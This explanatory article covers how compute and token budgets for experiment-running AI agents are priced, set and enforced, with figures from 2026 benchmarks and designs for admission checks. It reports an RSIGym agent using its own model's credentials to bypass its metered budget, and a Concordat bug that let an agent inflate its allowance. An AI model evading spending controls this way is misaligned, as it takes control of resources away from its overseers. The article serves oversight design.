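# Compute quotas and spending authority for experiment-running AI agents

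## What an experiment-running agent spends and who authorises it

An experiment-running agent is an AI system that plans machine-learning experiments, launches the computing jobs, and uses the results to choose the next ones. It consists of a large language model and ordinary software that lets the model edit files, issue commands and send jobs to other machines. Those jobs mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which a research group owns, shares with other groups or rents by the hour. In older kinds of automated search, such as a sweep over training settings, a person fixes the number of trials and their rough cost beforehand. An agent decides what to run as it goes, so someone has to settle in advance how much it may spend before a human must agree, and what will stop it if it exceeds that limit.

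Limiting an agent's spending raises accounting and engineering questions, such as what the work costs, where a limit sits, and how quickly it takes effect. A limit meant to save money can also change what the agent finds, because an agent on a small budget runs small experiments, and a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one.

### One cycle of work

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe leaving a single language model in charge of designing an image-recognition network for about ten weeks. The agent worked on a shared cluster, a pool of machines with many users. It began each session by reading a log of everything it had tried. It then proposed one change, wrote down its reasons, edited the code, and checked that the new version stayed within its budget for model size and compute. Next,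 it submitted one job to the scheduler, the program that assigns waiting jobs to free machines, and ended its turn. When the job had finished, an outside signal woke the agent. It read the training log, kept the change if the score was better than the best so far, undid it if not, and went on to the next idea.

Humans wrote the research brief, which set the compute budget, and occasionally stepped in to repair a fault, redirect the research or move to a harder problem. The agent chose the individual experiments. It submitted about 150 jobs, and those that ran properly took a median of roughly two and a half hours. The longest job took six days.

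Larger systems divide the same cycle among several agents. Hogan, Chen and colleagues built one such system at the bank Morgan Stanley (*AlphaLab*, 2026). Its "Strategist" model proposes experiments, and its "Worker" models write, test and submit the code and later write up the outcome. A conventional program, which makes no model calls, passes each freed GPU to the next job in line. When a job fails, a Worker gets two attempts to repair it.

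The cycle costs money at several points. When an agent proposes an experiment, writes code or reads results, it uses tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and model providers charge for every one. The agent has little to do during training, and a well-built system makes no model calls then. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) breaks down a day's token bill for such a system: about $0.05 to think up the experiment, $0.08 to write and launch it, nothing during six to eight hours of training, and $0.03 to read the result. Querying the model every five minutes through an eight-hour run would add 96 calls and about $0.50. These figures describe Zhang's own software, and the pattern across the phases is more believable than the totals, because the figures do not quite agree with one another. The headline cost of $0.08 a day leaves out the launching step, and an estimate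 of over $50 a day for naive checking becomes $1.60 in the detailed breakdown.

GPU time costs money from the moment an agent reserves the machines, whether or not it uses them well. *AIProver* (2026), a project that translates mathematical research into a form that computers can check, reserved two Nvidia H100 GPUs for three days to run its language model. It charged each system in its comparison for the full three days, even though some finished sooner, because it counted the whole reservation as consumed.

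The remaining metered cloud costs are for ordinary processors to prepare data and test code, isolated environments ("sandboxes") to run programs safely, and storage. Processor time is much cheaper than H100 time. From October 2026 Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, charges $0.015 an hour for one virtual processor and $4.50 an hour for one H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Storage is easy to overlook because its charges continue after the job has ended. An agent that saves a copy of the model after every run and never deletes one adds to the monthly bill with each experiment, including the failed ones.

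### From GPU-hours to dollars

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor held for one hour. Eight processors held for three hours make 24 GPU-hours, and so do 24 processors held for one hour. The cost follows directly:

cost = number of GPUs × hours held × price per GPU-hour

For illustration, take a round price of $3. A job that holds 8 GPUs for 6 hours uses 48 GPU-hours and costs $144.

Actual prices vary widely around that figure. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The illustrative job would cost about $132 at the first price, $169 at the second, $216 at Nebius, and $330 at the Amazon list price of $6.88 that *AIProver* used to value its GPU time. (That project ran on a shared cluster that charges in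 "service units", so its dollar figure is a conversion rather than an amount anyone paid.) When prices change, a budget of 48 GPU-hours still provides the same amount of computing, but only a budget of $144 limits spending. The amount of computing in a GPU-hour also depends on the chip, since an hour on a newer processor does more work and costs more.

The size of the jobs determines whether tokens or GPUs make up most of the bill. At AlphaLab's scale, the two costs are of the same order. Hogan and colleagues put the tokens for most 50-experiment campaigns at $150 to $200, and estimate that renting the GPUs would have added $100 to $600. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that sets agents research tasks drawn from published papers, reports over $300 in model fees and about $360 in GPU time for one full pass.

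When jobs are small, tokens cost more than GPU time. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, had agents rebuild the experiments of 1,000 published papers, chosen partly because they were cheap to run. The median paper took 76 jobs but only 0.4 GPU-hours, which is $1.20 at the illustrative price. It also took 28 million input tokens, which would have cost between $17 and $70 at the $0.60 to $2.50 per million that AlphaLab's bills imply. The two projects used different mixes of models, so this estimate is rough, but even its low end is more than ten times the GPU cost. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) reports the same imbalance in a project whose agent tuned a program and trained no model. There, the agent's own reading and planning was the largest expense.

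When training runs are long, GPU time instead makes up most of the cost. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours, or $7,200 at $3 per GPU-hour, though this is a rough estimate because the cluster mixed older and newer chips. A limit on GPU-hours alone would have covered most of that project's likely cost, but almost none of the cost of a typical paper in *Scientist World*.

A stated budget therefore means little unless the reader knows which costs it covers. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent $500 per run for training and other services, and billed the agent's own tokens separately. The $22 per agent-hour in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) covers both tokens and model training.

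### Quota, hard cap, spending alert, spending authority

People use "budget" and "limit" loosely for four arrangements that have quite different effects.

A quota limits how much of a resource someone may use at once or within a period, such as "no more than eight GPUs at a time". This quota keeps one user from taking the whole cluster but does very little to limit total use. A user could run eight GPUs continuously for 30 days, at a cost of $17,280 at the illustrative price, without exceeding it. The same holds for tokens. *RSI-Master* (2026), a system in which agents try to improve a language model, allowed its agents two million tokens a minute from outside models. That rate would allow 1.44 billion tokens over a twelve-hour run, and the total is bounded because the time limit ends the run.

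A hard cap refuses or stops work once spending reaches it. The replication study *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) used a routine in its code that added up the logged cost before every call to a paid model and was set to stop all runs at $150 for the project. Each experiment also had a smaller cap. The most expensive early experiment cost $20.96 against a cap of $25.

A spending alert is a message sent when spending passes a set level, and it doesn't stop the spending by itself. Alerts and caps are easy to confuse because the same software often provides both. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway for requests to language models, in which a budget rule consists of a threshold and a set of actions to take when spending reaches it. Such a rule is an alert if it only notifies someone and a cap if it blocks the next request, so the threshold alone isn't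 enough to tell them apart.

Spending authority is the amount an agent may commit without a human's approval, and it can be far less than the money available. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for coordinating agents, distinguishes this authority from the available budget. A model can request a step that needs approval, but only a separate approver can grant it. A run stops when its allowance of tokens, tool calls or dollars reaches zero, regardless of any approval.

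Suppose that an agent has a quota of eight GPUs at once, a hard cap of $1,000 a month, an alert at $800 and authority to commit $100 per job. It has spent $700 this month and now proposes the $144 job. The job needs exactly eight GPUs, so it fits within the quota, and it would bring the month's total to $844, which is under the cap. The alert would go out partway through the run but wouldn't stop it. However, $144 exceeds the agent's $100 spending authority, so a person has to approve the job before it starts. If the team had set only the alert, both this job and the next would have run without approval.

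A cloud provider or cluster administrator usually sets the quota, whoever pays the bill sets the cap, and the person responsible for the research decides how much the agent may commit without approval. An agent can therefore be well within one limit while far exceeding another.

### Who holds the credentials

These limits work only if the agent has no other way to obtain compute. That depends on who holds the credentials, the secret keys that a cloud or model provider accepts as proof that the account holder will pay. If the key is in the agent's workspace, neither a budget in its instructions nor a budget check in a script it can edit can stop it from buying compute directly from the provider. The agent may do this unintentionally, for instance by running a program copied from a public example that uses whatever key it finds to rent machines without going through the check.

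If a separate program holds the key, the agent must request every job through that program, which can reject the request. Lu and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't be trusted to enforce its own compute budget just because its instructions tell it to be careful, and they add a layer between the agent and the machines to check each request. Meng and colleagues keep the providers' keys on their platform and issue the agent one key per run, with the budget attached. But the agent could still access the credentials for its own model, and in one run it used them to send requests that didn't count against the budget.

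When the check runs outside the agent, the limit also depends on the checking code being correct. An early version of *Concordat* let an agent transfer a negative amount of budget to another agent, which increased the first agent's allowance. It also ignored a dollar budget that had run out. The next version fixed both faults.

### Reasons for a limit, and against a tight one

The most obvious reason to limit an agent's compute is waste. In one AlphaLab campaign, 17 of the 45 experiments run by GPT-5.2 produced no valid measurement, compared with 1 of 37 run by Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task. A team cannot always know beforehand how many of a campaign's experiments will fail this way.

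On shared machines, the loss also falls on other people. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) passes on an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. Lu and colleagues add that if one agent can take compute from the rest, a comparison between agents partly measures how much compute each one got.

Compute is also valuable enough to steal. An agent, or an intruder who controls one, could use rented GPUs for work unrelated to the research. A limit bounds the loss even if nobody foresaw the misuse.

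An agent can also submit jobs at night and in parallel, faster than anyone can read its reasons for them. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which discusses software agents in companies, treats human attention as a separate budget that an agent's work uses up, along with money and tolerance for risk. On that view, an agent should have only as much freedom as its supervisors can keep up with, even if there is money left.

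One argument against a tight limit is that it can leave the agent idle. An agent that has used its daily allowance by noon does nothing until the next day, and one that needs approval must wait until somebody answers. Waiting can also cost money. If the team has already reserved the eight GPUs for the illustrative job, a ten-hour wait for approval costs $240, more than the job itself. *Teaming Up with AI* calls plain usage limits a quick but naive fix for overspending, and observes that users' own improvised rules can hold spending down without ensuring that the money goes where it does the most good.

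For research, the most important objection to a tight limit is that it influences which experiments the agent proposes. An agent whose budget covers only short runs on small models will propose only those. Such runs can't answer some questions, such as whether a training method still helps after a week of training, and the agent may confidently answer a different question instead.

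## How much compute agents are given today

In most of the projects published in 2026, the most an agent could use on one research problem was between 17 and 70 GPU-hours, usually on a single GPU. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $50 to $210. Meta has tested an agent with several hundred GPU-hours, and one academic project used about 2,400 over ten weeks.

Most of these figures come from benchmarks, which give every agent the same tasks and resources so that researchers can compare results. Benchmark designers often keep the allowance low so that other groups can afford to repeat the test. A company may give its own agents far more compute.

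### Allowances in benchmarks and research projects

*ResearchGym* gives an agent one GPU for 12 to 24 hours and $10 to $20 for calls to language models. It uses five machine-learning papers that conferences singled out in 2025, and removes each paper's new method but keeps the data, the older methods and the scoring code. The agent has to invent a method that beats the older ones. The five papers were chosen from 1,387 candidates. Among other requirements, their experiments had to need either no GPU or one with at most 24 gigabytes of memory, less than a third of what an H100 has, so the small budget excluded some research questions from the benchmark.

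An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 attempts, though in that attempt it also beat the original paper's method. Its progress levelled off after about nine hours, so more time probably wouldn't have helped much. The designers say it repeatedly managed time and resources poorly, among other faults.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model writes and runs the code. Each attempt has one H100 and ends after 40 hours of GPU activity or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Human experts worked under the same limits.

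*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapts autoresearch, a testbed by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which every run trains a small language model for the same fixed time. An agent may launch 100 experiments, each of which trains for up to 600 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The total is at most 16.7 GPU-hours of training.

The Meta agent described in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) had more hardware, running experiments on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs at once. The paper reports results after 24 and 72 hours, or 192 and 576 GPU-hours. Any single program stops after nine hours, so a stalled one can't hold its GPU indefinitely.

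In the table below, a limit is the most that an agent may use, and a record is what agents actually used.

| Project | Date | What the figure covers | Amount | Limit or record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen and colleagues | 2026 | Launches per search, and training time per launch | 100 launches of up to 600 seconds on one A100 | Limit |
| *ResearchGym* | 2026 | Time on one GPU, and fees for language models | 12–24 hours and $10–$20 per task | Limit |
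| *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn | 2026 | GPU activity and total time per attempt | 40 hours and 120 hours on one H100 | Limit |
| *Scientist World*, Lu and colleagues | 2026 | GPU time for rebuilding one paper's experiments | 70 GPU-hours | Limit |
| *Scientist World*, Lu and colleagues | 2026 | GPU time for rebuilding one paper's experiments | 0.4 GPU-hours (median) | Record |
| *RSIGym*, Meng and colleagues | 2026 | Training and other services per benchmark run | $500 | Limit |
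| *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 2026 | GPUs in use at once, and time per program | 8 H200s and 9 hours | Limit |
| *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic | April 2026 | Tokens and model training | About $18,000 over 800 agent-hours | Record |
| Ten-week architecture project, Safdar and Saadeldin | 2026 | GPU time for the whole project | About 2,400 GPU-hours in about 150 jobs | Record |

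Agents often use far less than their limit. The 1,000 papers in *Scientist World* could have used 70 GPU-hours each, or 70,000 in total, but Lu and colleagues report a total of 2,286, which is less than the ten-week project alone used. The low total is unsurprising because they let the agents shrink experiments that already needed little compute. In *Auto-Research Arena*, two of the research systems used on average only 15 and 30 of their 100 launches when they ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while three others used all or nearly all of them. A team that budgets by adding up its agents' limits may therefore reserve much more compute than the agents need.

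### What each unit leaves out

A time limit doesn't restrict compute unless something also fixes the number of GPUs. *ResearchGym* compares itself with RE-Bench, another benchmark, which gives agents 8 to 32 hours and 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, as much as eight H100s have. An agent using eight H100s for the minimum of eight hours would use 64 GPU-hours, more than twice the 24 GPU-hours an agent would use in a full day on *ResearchGym*'s single GPU.

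A limit on launches has a similar gap, because one launch may train a model for a minute or for a month. Chen and colleagues close it by limiting training to 600 seconds per run. They count a launch from the moment the GPU starts work, so a run that crashes immediately uses as much of the allowance as a successful one. Preparing the program and testing the trained model take extra GPU time, so 100 full-length launches would use more than 16.7 GPU-hours.

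A limit on GPU-hours doesn't cover the agent's own tokens, which cost more than the GPU-hours for the typical paper in *Scientist World*. *TasteVal* lets a model generate unlimited tokens while it plans, provided that it finishes within 120 hours.

*TasteVal*'s 40 hours also differ from billed GPU-hours, because Jaffe and Sherburn count time only while the H100 reports some activity. Rental companies also charge for idle time, so an attempt that lasts the full 120 hours could cost $360 at the illustrative price, three times what 40 hours would cost. Counting only active time suits comparisons between researchers because it doesn't penalise those who leave the GPU idle while they think, but it is a poor guide to spending.

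A dollar limit can cover GPUs, tokens and storage together. In *RSIGym*, an agent decides how to divide its $500 among training, testing, and buying training examples from a stronger model. However, a dollar limit on its own lets an agent take many GPUs at once and spend everything within an hour, which could hold up other people's work on a shared cluster.

Total spending also depends on the number of runs or agents. Meng and colleagues compared six models on five benchmarks, so at $500 a run their main experiment could have used up to $15,000 in services. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports spending per agent-hour, an hour of work by one agent, so a team that runs more agents in parallel spends faster at the same rate per agent-hour.

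### Ten weeks on a shared cluster

In Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project, the agent could submit any job it designed without asking anyone. The researchers allowed it one job at a time because they wanted each result to follow from a single change. Jobs used one GPU in the early phases and two in the last phase, the most the cluster allowed one user.

For each phase, the researchers set a budget in the agent's brief that limited the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and the amount of arithmetic the network performs. This kept the networks small but didn't limit how long the agent could train them. Safdar and Saadeldin report the 2,400 GPU-hours as the amount used, and the reported limits don't include a total for the project. In practice, the cluster's quota limited the total. Two GPUs held for all ten weeks would come to 3,360 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at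 the illustrative price, and the agent used roughly 70% of those hours.

A rule of one job at a time does not limit how much each job costs, and costs varied widely. At the illustrative price, the median run would cost about $7.50 on one GPU, while the longest, at six days on two GPUs, would cost $864.

The human researchers decided when to move to larger problems that needed more compute. The agent began with networks of about 6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The researchers then raised the limit to about 22 million parameters and moved to a version with 100 categories. For the last phase, they chose ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and set up screening runs followed by longer validation runs. The validation runs used most of the project's GPU time.

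In the last phase, the agent tried 18 ideas and kept two, which together raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The researchers then ended the project because they judged that such a small gain didn't justify a full validation of the final design, which would have taken another week of H100 time. The agent therefore had wide authority over ordinary experiments, while humans controlled the scale of the work and the most compute-intensive test of its final result.

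The human role went beyond compute. Safdar and Saadeldin list every intervention and call them all strategic. They gave the agent access to published research when its progress slowed, told it to retune its training settings after the move to a larger scale, and later asked it to change the network's structure instead of making small adjustments. Before the ImageNet phase, they required bolder ideas and offered five example directions. The agent tried versions of all five, so the researchers had some influence over individual experiments too. They also spent one to two hours a day watching for faults during active phases.

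This evidence comes from one run of one agent, with no comparison group. It shows that an agent can manage about 150 jobs with little approval when the jobs are small and run one after another. An agent that launched many jobs in parallel would give its supervisors less time to notice a mistake.

### What the laboratories disclose

The large AI companies have begun to publish usage figures for their internal research agents, but these figures don't include limits on how much an agent may spend.

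OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of language-model output a day. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, about as much as the GPU time for the whole ten-week project would cost at the illustrative price. OpenAI values this use at the prices it charges outside customers, so its own costs may be lower. The figures exclude GPU time for any experiments the agents launched.

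Across OpenAI's research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute supply had grown considerably over the same period, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

According to the same post, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. This resembles the division of authority in the ten-week project. OpenAI does not specify a job size above which an agent needs approval, or a limit on the GPU-hours an agent or researcher may use.

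OpenAI reports that it confined Astra to more secure research environments on 7 August, and that over the next week the GPUs allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers put most of those GPUs to other uses. Increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the fall, and the total hardly changed. Restricting one type of job may therefore save little compute if the overall allowance stays the same.

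Later in September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were active on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. In one sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven portion.

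These percentages show how Anthropic divides its compute between purposes, but not how much one agent may use. Raj also reports that a monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect and blocks about 1 in 47,000, but mentions no spending limit among its checks. With so many agents, a limit on each job would do little to control total spending, so a company would also need a limit on all its agents together. For illustration, if each of the 30,000 agents launched one $144 job, the bill would be $4.3 million, although many of them do engineering work and may never train a model.

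Meta's figures in *AIRA2*, eight GPUs and nine hours per program, are more precise because they describe the set-up of a published experiment. The company's other agents could have higher or lower limits.

### Compared with a frontier training run

These allowances are tiny beside the compute needed to train a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. OpenAI reports GPU allocation only as percentages, so a comparison has to assume the size of a run. Suppose that a company holds 20,000 GPUs for 90 days:

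20,000 GPUs × 90 days × 24 hours = 43.2 million GPU-hours

At $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $130 million. This illustrative figure isn't an estimate for any particular model, and it excludes staff, data, and the experiments before the final run.

The same compute would be enough for about 1.1 million *TasteVal* attempts at 40 GPU-hours each, 225,000 one-day runs of Meta's agent, or 18,000 projects like Safdar and Saadeldin's. Even if the assumed run is ten times too large, the corrected amount would still be enough for more than 100,000 *TasteVal* attempts.

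With so little compute, agents mostly train very small models or make limited changes to existing ones. The starting program in *Auto-Research Arena* trains a model of 50 million parameters on about 400 million tokens. Agents in *RSIGym* can work with larger models because they use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

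## How limits per job, per day and per project are enforced

A budget limits an agent's spending only if a program outside the agent can refuse jobs before they start and stop them while they run. Writing "spend no more than $500" in the agent's instructions does neither. The model may overlook the limit after hundreds of turns, miscalculate its costs, or underestimate how long a job will take. The instruction also has no effect on software the agent has already started, such as a script that keeps submitting jobs without further input from the model.

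Instructions are still useful for planning. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce results from 100 published machine-learning papers and gave each attempt a fixed number of GPU-hours. The agent's instructions list a rate for each type of hardware for planning, but a separate meter calculates the charges without using that list. The agent's ordinary commands have no GPU access. It can use a GPU only by calling one tool, which checks the budget.

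### From request to refund

Enforcement begins when the agent requests a number of GPUs and a maximum run time for the job. In *Scientist World*, Lu and colleagues have the agent write this request in a short file and end its turn. Their software returns any request it can't interpret.

The software then calculates the most the job could cost, using the earlier cost formula with the time limit in place of the hours held. For the illustrative job, which has a six-hour limit, this is $144. Even if the agent expects the job to finish in four hours, the software uses the limit because that estimate may be wrong. A job without a time limit has no maximum cost, so the software must either refuse it or impose a limit. The calculation should also include anything else the job can buy. For example, a call to a paid language model can cost at most the price of its input plus the price of the longest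 answer the request allows.

Next comes the admission check, which decides whether the remaining budget allows the job. If it does, the software makes a reservation, setting aside the job's highest possible cost until the job ends:

```
when the agent requests a job:
    max_cost = gpus × time_limit × price
    if spent + reserved + max_cost ≤ budget:
        reserved = reserved + max_cost
        start the job
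    else:
        refuse the job

when the job ends, or the software stops it:
    reserved = reserved − max_cost
    spent = spent + actual_cost
```

Here `spent` is the cost of finished jobs and `reserved` is the total set aside for running ones. The check and the reservation must happen as a single step while other requests wait. Otherwise, two requests could read the same balance before either had reserved anything.

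While the job runs, a meter records its GPU time, and the software stops the job if it reaches its time limit. When the job ends, the software replaces the reservation with the actual cost. If the $144 job finishes after four hours, it has cost $96, and the other $48 becomes available again.

If a team sets limits per job, per day and per project, the software runs the check once for each. Suppose the limits are $150, $500 and $3,000, and today's jobs have spent $300 and reserved another $100. The $144 job is within the per-job limit, and the project has plenty left, but the job could bring today's total to $544, so the software refuses it. The software should report which limit caused the refusal, because an agent can shrink a job that is too large but may do better to wait if the day's money has run out.

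A meter records only the spending that passes through it. In the *RSIGym* run where the agent used its own model's credentials to avoid the budget, the agent's recorded balance did not change. A separate monitoring agent noticed the requests, and Meng and colleagues stopped the run after 15 requests had succeeded, at a cost of about $0.06. A team without such a monitor could find the discrepancy by comparing its records with the provider's bill, but only after the money was spent.

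### When several jobs check the same balance

Agents often run jobs in parallel, so a balance check won't prevent overspending unless the system also reserves money for each job it approves. Suppose an agent has $500 left and submits ten jobs at once, each of which could cost $100. Without reservations, each job is checked against the full $500, so all ten start, and together they may spend $1,000.

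With reservations, the system sets aside $100 for the first job, which leaves $400 for the second. After five jobs the budget is fully reserved, and the other five have to wait.

Reservations also tie up money that jobs may never use. Suppose each job actually costs $40. When the first five finish, they have spent $200, and the remaining $300 is enough to start three more. The agent can complete 11 jobs this way for $440, but it can't start another because the last $60 doesn't cover a $100 reservation. Without reservations, it could have run 12 jobs at once for $480. The agent loses only one job here, but the work takes longer, and requesting far more time than the jobs need makes the delay worse.

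Stopping jobs in progress also bounds the loss. If the software meters the ten jobs as they run, it can stop them all once their combined cost reaches $500. The team then has ten half-finished jobs, each stopped at about $50, whereas reservations would have paid for five complete ones. The stop also takes effect a little late, so there is some overshoot, or money spent beyond the limit:

overshoot ≤ spending rate × (time between meter readings + time needed to stop)

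If each of the ten jobs uses eight GPUs at $3 an hour per GPU, together they cost $240 an hour. If the software reads the meter every five minutes and takes one minute to stop the jobs, the overshoot is at most $24. With hourly readings, it could reach $244. If the software records costs only when jobs end, the records come too late to prevent any of the spending, and the ten jobs can use the full $1,000. Cloud providers' billing limits can have a similar delay.

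A team therefore needs both reservations, which prevent overspending as long as the cost estimates are upper bounds, and a forced stop, which limits the excess when an estimate is too low.

### Four research systems

The research systems below all check a request before work starts, but they charge for it at different times.

| System | What it checks first | When it charges | What happens when the budget runs out |
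|---|---|---|---|
| *RSIGym*, Meng and colleagues | Permissions and remaining dollars | After the work, with a running total for training | Paid calls end, and training in progress stops |
| *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues | Whether the highest possible cost fits the balance | For all the time the agent holds GPUs | The agent loses its GPUs and writes a final report |
| *Scientist World*, Lu and colleagues | Remaining GPU-hours, simultaneous use, resource type and job length | When a job finishes | The agent can submit no more jobs and must wrap up |
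| *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen and colleagues | Remaining launches | When GPU work begins | The agent can launch no more experiments |

*RSIGym* has five services, for tasks such as training, running models and testing. All of them use the same authorisation service, which stores each run's budget and permissions and keeps an itemised record of costs. A single budget therefore covers an agent's training and testing, even when different companies supply the computing. Meng and colleagues call their budget control "fail-closed", a term for systems that refuse work when a check fails or can't be completed.

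Agents in *RSIGym* can run several experiments in parallel, and the paper doesn't describe reserving money for each job. If the software works as described, several jobs could pass the budget check against the same remaining balance. The running total and forced stop would limit overspending on training, but the paper doesn't mention a similar stop for tests already under way. The experiments give little evidence of how large the overspending could be, because agents with $1,000 for a run never used it up.

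*RECLAIM* avoids the parallel-jobs error more simply, because an agent holds only one group of GPUs at a time. Before granting the group, the software multiplies the number of GPUs by the longest time the agent may hold them, and refuses if the result exceeds the agent's remaining GPU-hours. In one published log, a command that took about eight minutes on one GPU used 0.136 GPU-hours and left the agent with 5.07 of its original 8. The agent could then have held two GPUs for two hours (4 GPU-hours), but the software would have refused two GPUs for three hours (6 GPU-hours).

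Salunkhe and colleagues don't count time in the cluster's queue against the agent's GPU-hours, but once the agent has the GPUs, they count the time it spends thinking between commands. This matches how rental companies bill, and it gives the agent a reason to plan before it asks for hardware. The forced stop also got little testing here, because agents used only 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours they received in total.

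The budget software in *Scientist World*, called Nexus, limits both how many GPUs a project may use at once and how long each job may run. Lu and colleagues describe charging for a job when it finishes and don't mention setting GPU-hours aside beforehand. Even so, the two limits together bound the overshoot, because the jobs running at any moment can't use more than this:

most that running jobs can use = GPUs allowed at once × longest job allowed

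With limits of eight GPUs and six hours, a project could exceed its budget by at most 48 GPU-hours, or $144. This bound is useful for a team whose scheduler can't make reservations, since most schedulers can enforce both limits.

Nexus also wakes the agent at regular intervals during a long job to read the latest logs. The agent can then cancel a run that is clearly failing, for instance because the training error is growing. If the agent doesn't answer in time, the job continues, so a missed reply doesn't end a good run. The job's time limit still caps the compute that a failing run can use.

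If a machine fails partway through a job, the software in *Scientist World* restarts the job from the beginning and doesn't count the lost hours in the agent's account. This is fair to the agent, but a rental company may still bill for those hours. If the illustrative job fails after five hours and then runs for its full six, the agent's account shows 48 GPU-hours, while the bill could be for 88, or $264 instead of $144. A team that adopts this rule needs a second record of what it owes.

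*Auto-Research Arena* doesn't need to estimate or meter costs, because every experiment uses one launch from an allowance of 100. The launch is deducted at the start, like a reservation, but is never refunded. Parallel launches can't exceed the allowance, provided the software updates the count before each one. An agent that abandons a bad run after 30 seconds doesn't get the launch back, so the allowance gives it no reason to stop early, though it does give it a reason to test its code thoroughly before using a GPU.

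### Limits in Slurm and Kubernetes

Many research groups already have software that can enforce some of these limits. Slurm, the scheduler *RECLAIM* runs on, is common on university and government clusters. Kubernetes, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers, is more common in companies and on rented machines.

Slurm groups users into accounts. An administrator can limit how many GPUs an account holds at once, how long each job runs, and how many GPU-minutes the account uses in total. A project allowance of 2,400 GPU-hours would be 144,000 GPU-minutes. Slurm enforces these limits only if the administrator has turned on enforcement in the cluster's settings.

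With basic enforcement, Slurm starts a job if the account hasn't reached its total, and may kill the job later if the account reaches it. Under the stricter "safe" setting, Slurm starts a job only if the account has enough left for the job to finish. This is close to the admission rule above, with GPU-minutes in place of dollars. Slurm can also limit the reserved part alone, which is the GPU-minutes that running jobs could still use.

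By default, Slurm's total gradually discounts past use, halving its weight every seven days, because Slurm also uses these records to share the cluster fairly. An account with a limit of 2,400 GPU-hours can therefore keep using about 238 GPU-hours a day indefinitely, which is nearly ten GPUs running day and night. A team that wants a fixed total for a project has to ask the administrator to turn this decay off.

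Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, which a company might assign to teams or projects. A "resource quota" limits how many GPUs the containers in a namespace may request at once. Kubernetes checks the quota when a program tries to create a group of containers, and refuses the request if it would exceed the limit. It updates its count as part of the check, so simultaneous requests can't all claim the same free GPU.

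When the containers finish, their GPUs become available again, and the quota doesn't track total GPU-hours or dollars. Kubernetes can also stop each job after a set time limit. The quota and the time limit restrict what is running at any moment, but a team that wants a budget per day or per project needs to add a program that tracks total use.

Neither system can account for the price of a rented GPU unless somebody supplies it. Slurm lets administrators give each resource a weight and limit the weighted total, so on a cluster with several types of GPU, they can make the faster ones count more toward the limit. If rental prices change, somebody must update the weights.

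### Calendar days and rolling windows

A daily limit usually resets at midnight, so an agent with a limit of $500 a day could spend $500 at 11 p.m. and another $500 at 1 a.m. without breaking the rule. This might happen even if the agent isn't trying to exploit the reset, because jobs held back by the limit all start when the new day begins.

A rolling limit covers the previous 24 hours, so the agent can't exceed it in any 24-hour period. Before each job, the software adds up what the agent has spent in that period and what it has reserved, and checks whether the new job still fits. Under a $500 limit, an agent that spends $300 at 10 a.m. and $200 at 4 p.m. can't start another job until 10 a.m. the next day, when the first $300 becomes available again.

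Rolling limits need a dated record of every charge, and people find them harder to predict. A calendar limit is simpler, but at worst it allows twice the daily amount to be spent within a short time. A team that can accept that loss may prefer the calendar limit, and can add an hourly limit to slow spending around midnight. In either case, the team must choose a time zone for its reports, because the cloud provider's day may begin at a different hour from the team's.

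Jobs that last several days also complicate daily limits. If the software charges the whole reservation to the day of launch, a $500 daily limit blocks the six-day, $864 job in Safdar and Saadeldin's project, although that job would spend only $144 a day. The software could instead reserve $144 on each of the six days. That allows the job but leaves less of each day's budget for later experiments.

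A project with a daily limit still needs a limit on its total spending, because the total can keep growing until someone ends the project. At $500 a day, it can reach $15,000 in 30 days.

### Retries and sub-agents

Retries can multiply the cost of a job after it has passed the check. With the two repair attempts that AlphaLab allows, the illustrative $144 job could cost up to $432 if it failed near the end each time. Kubernetes by default retries a failed job up to six times, so a job that fails in the last few minutes of every attempt could cost seven times the expected amount. A deadline on a Kubernetes job covers all attempts together, so it also limits retries.

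The safest method is to treat every retry as a new request that must pass the admission check. Reserving money for all possible attempts at the start would also work, but it would tie up $432 for a job that will probably succeed the first time.

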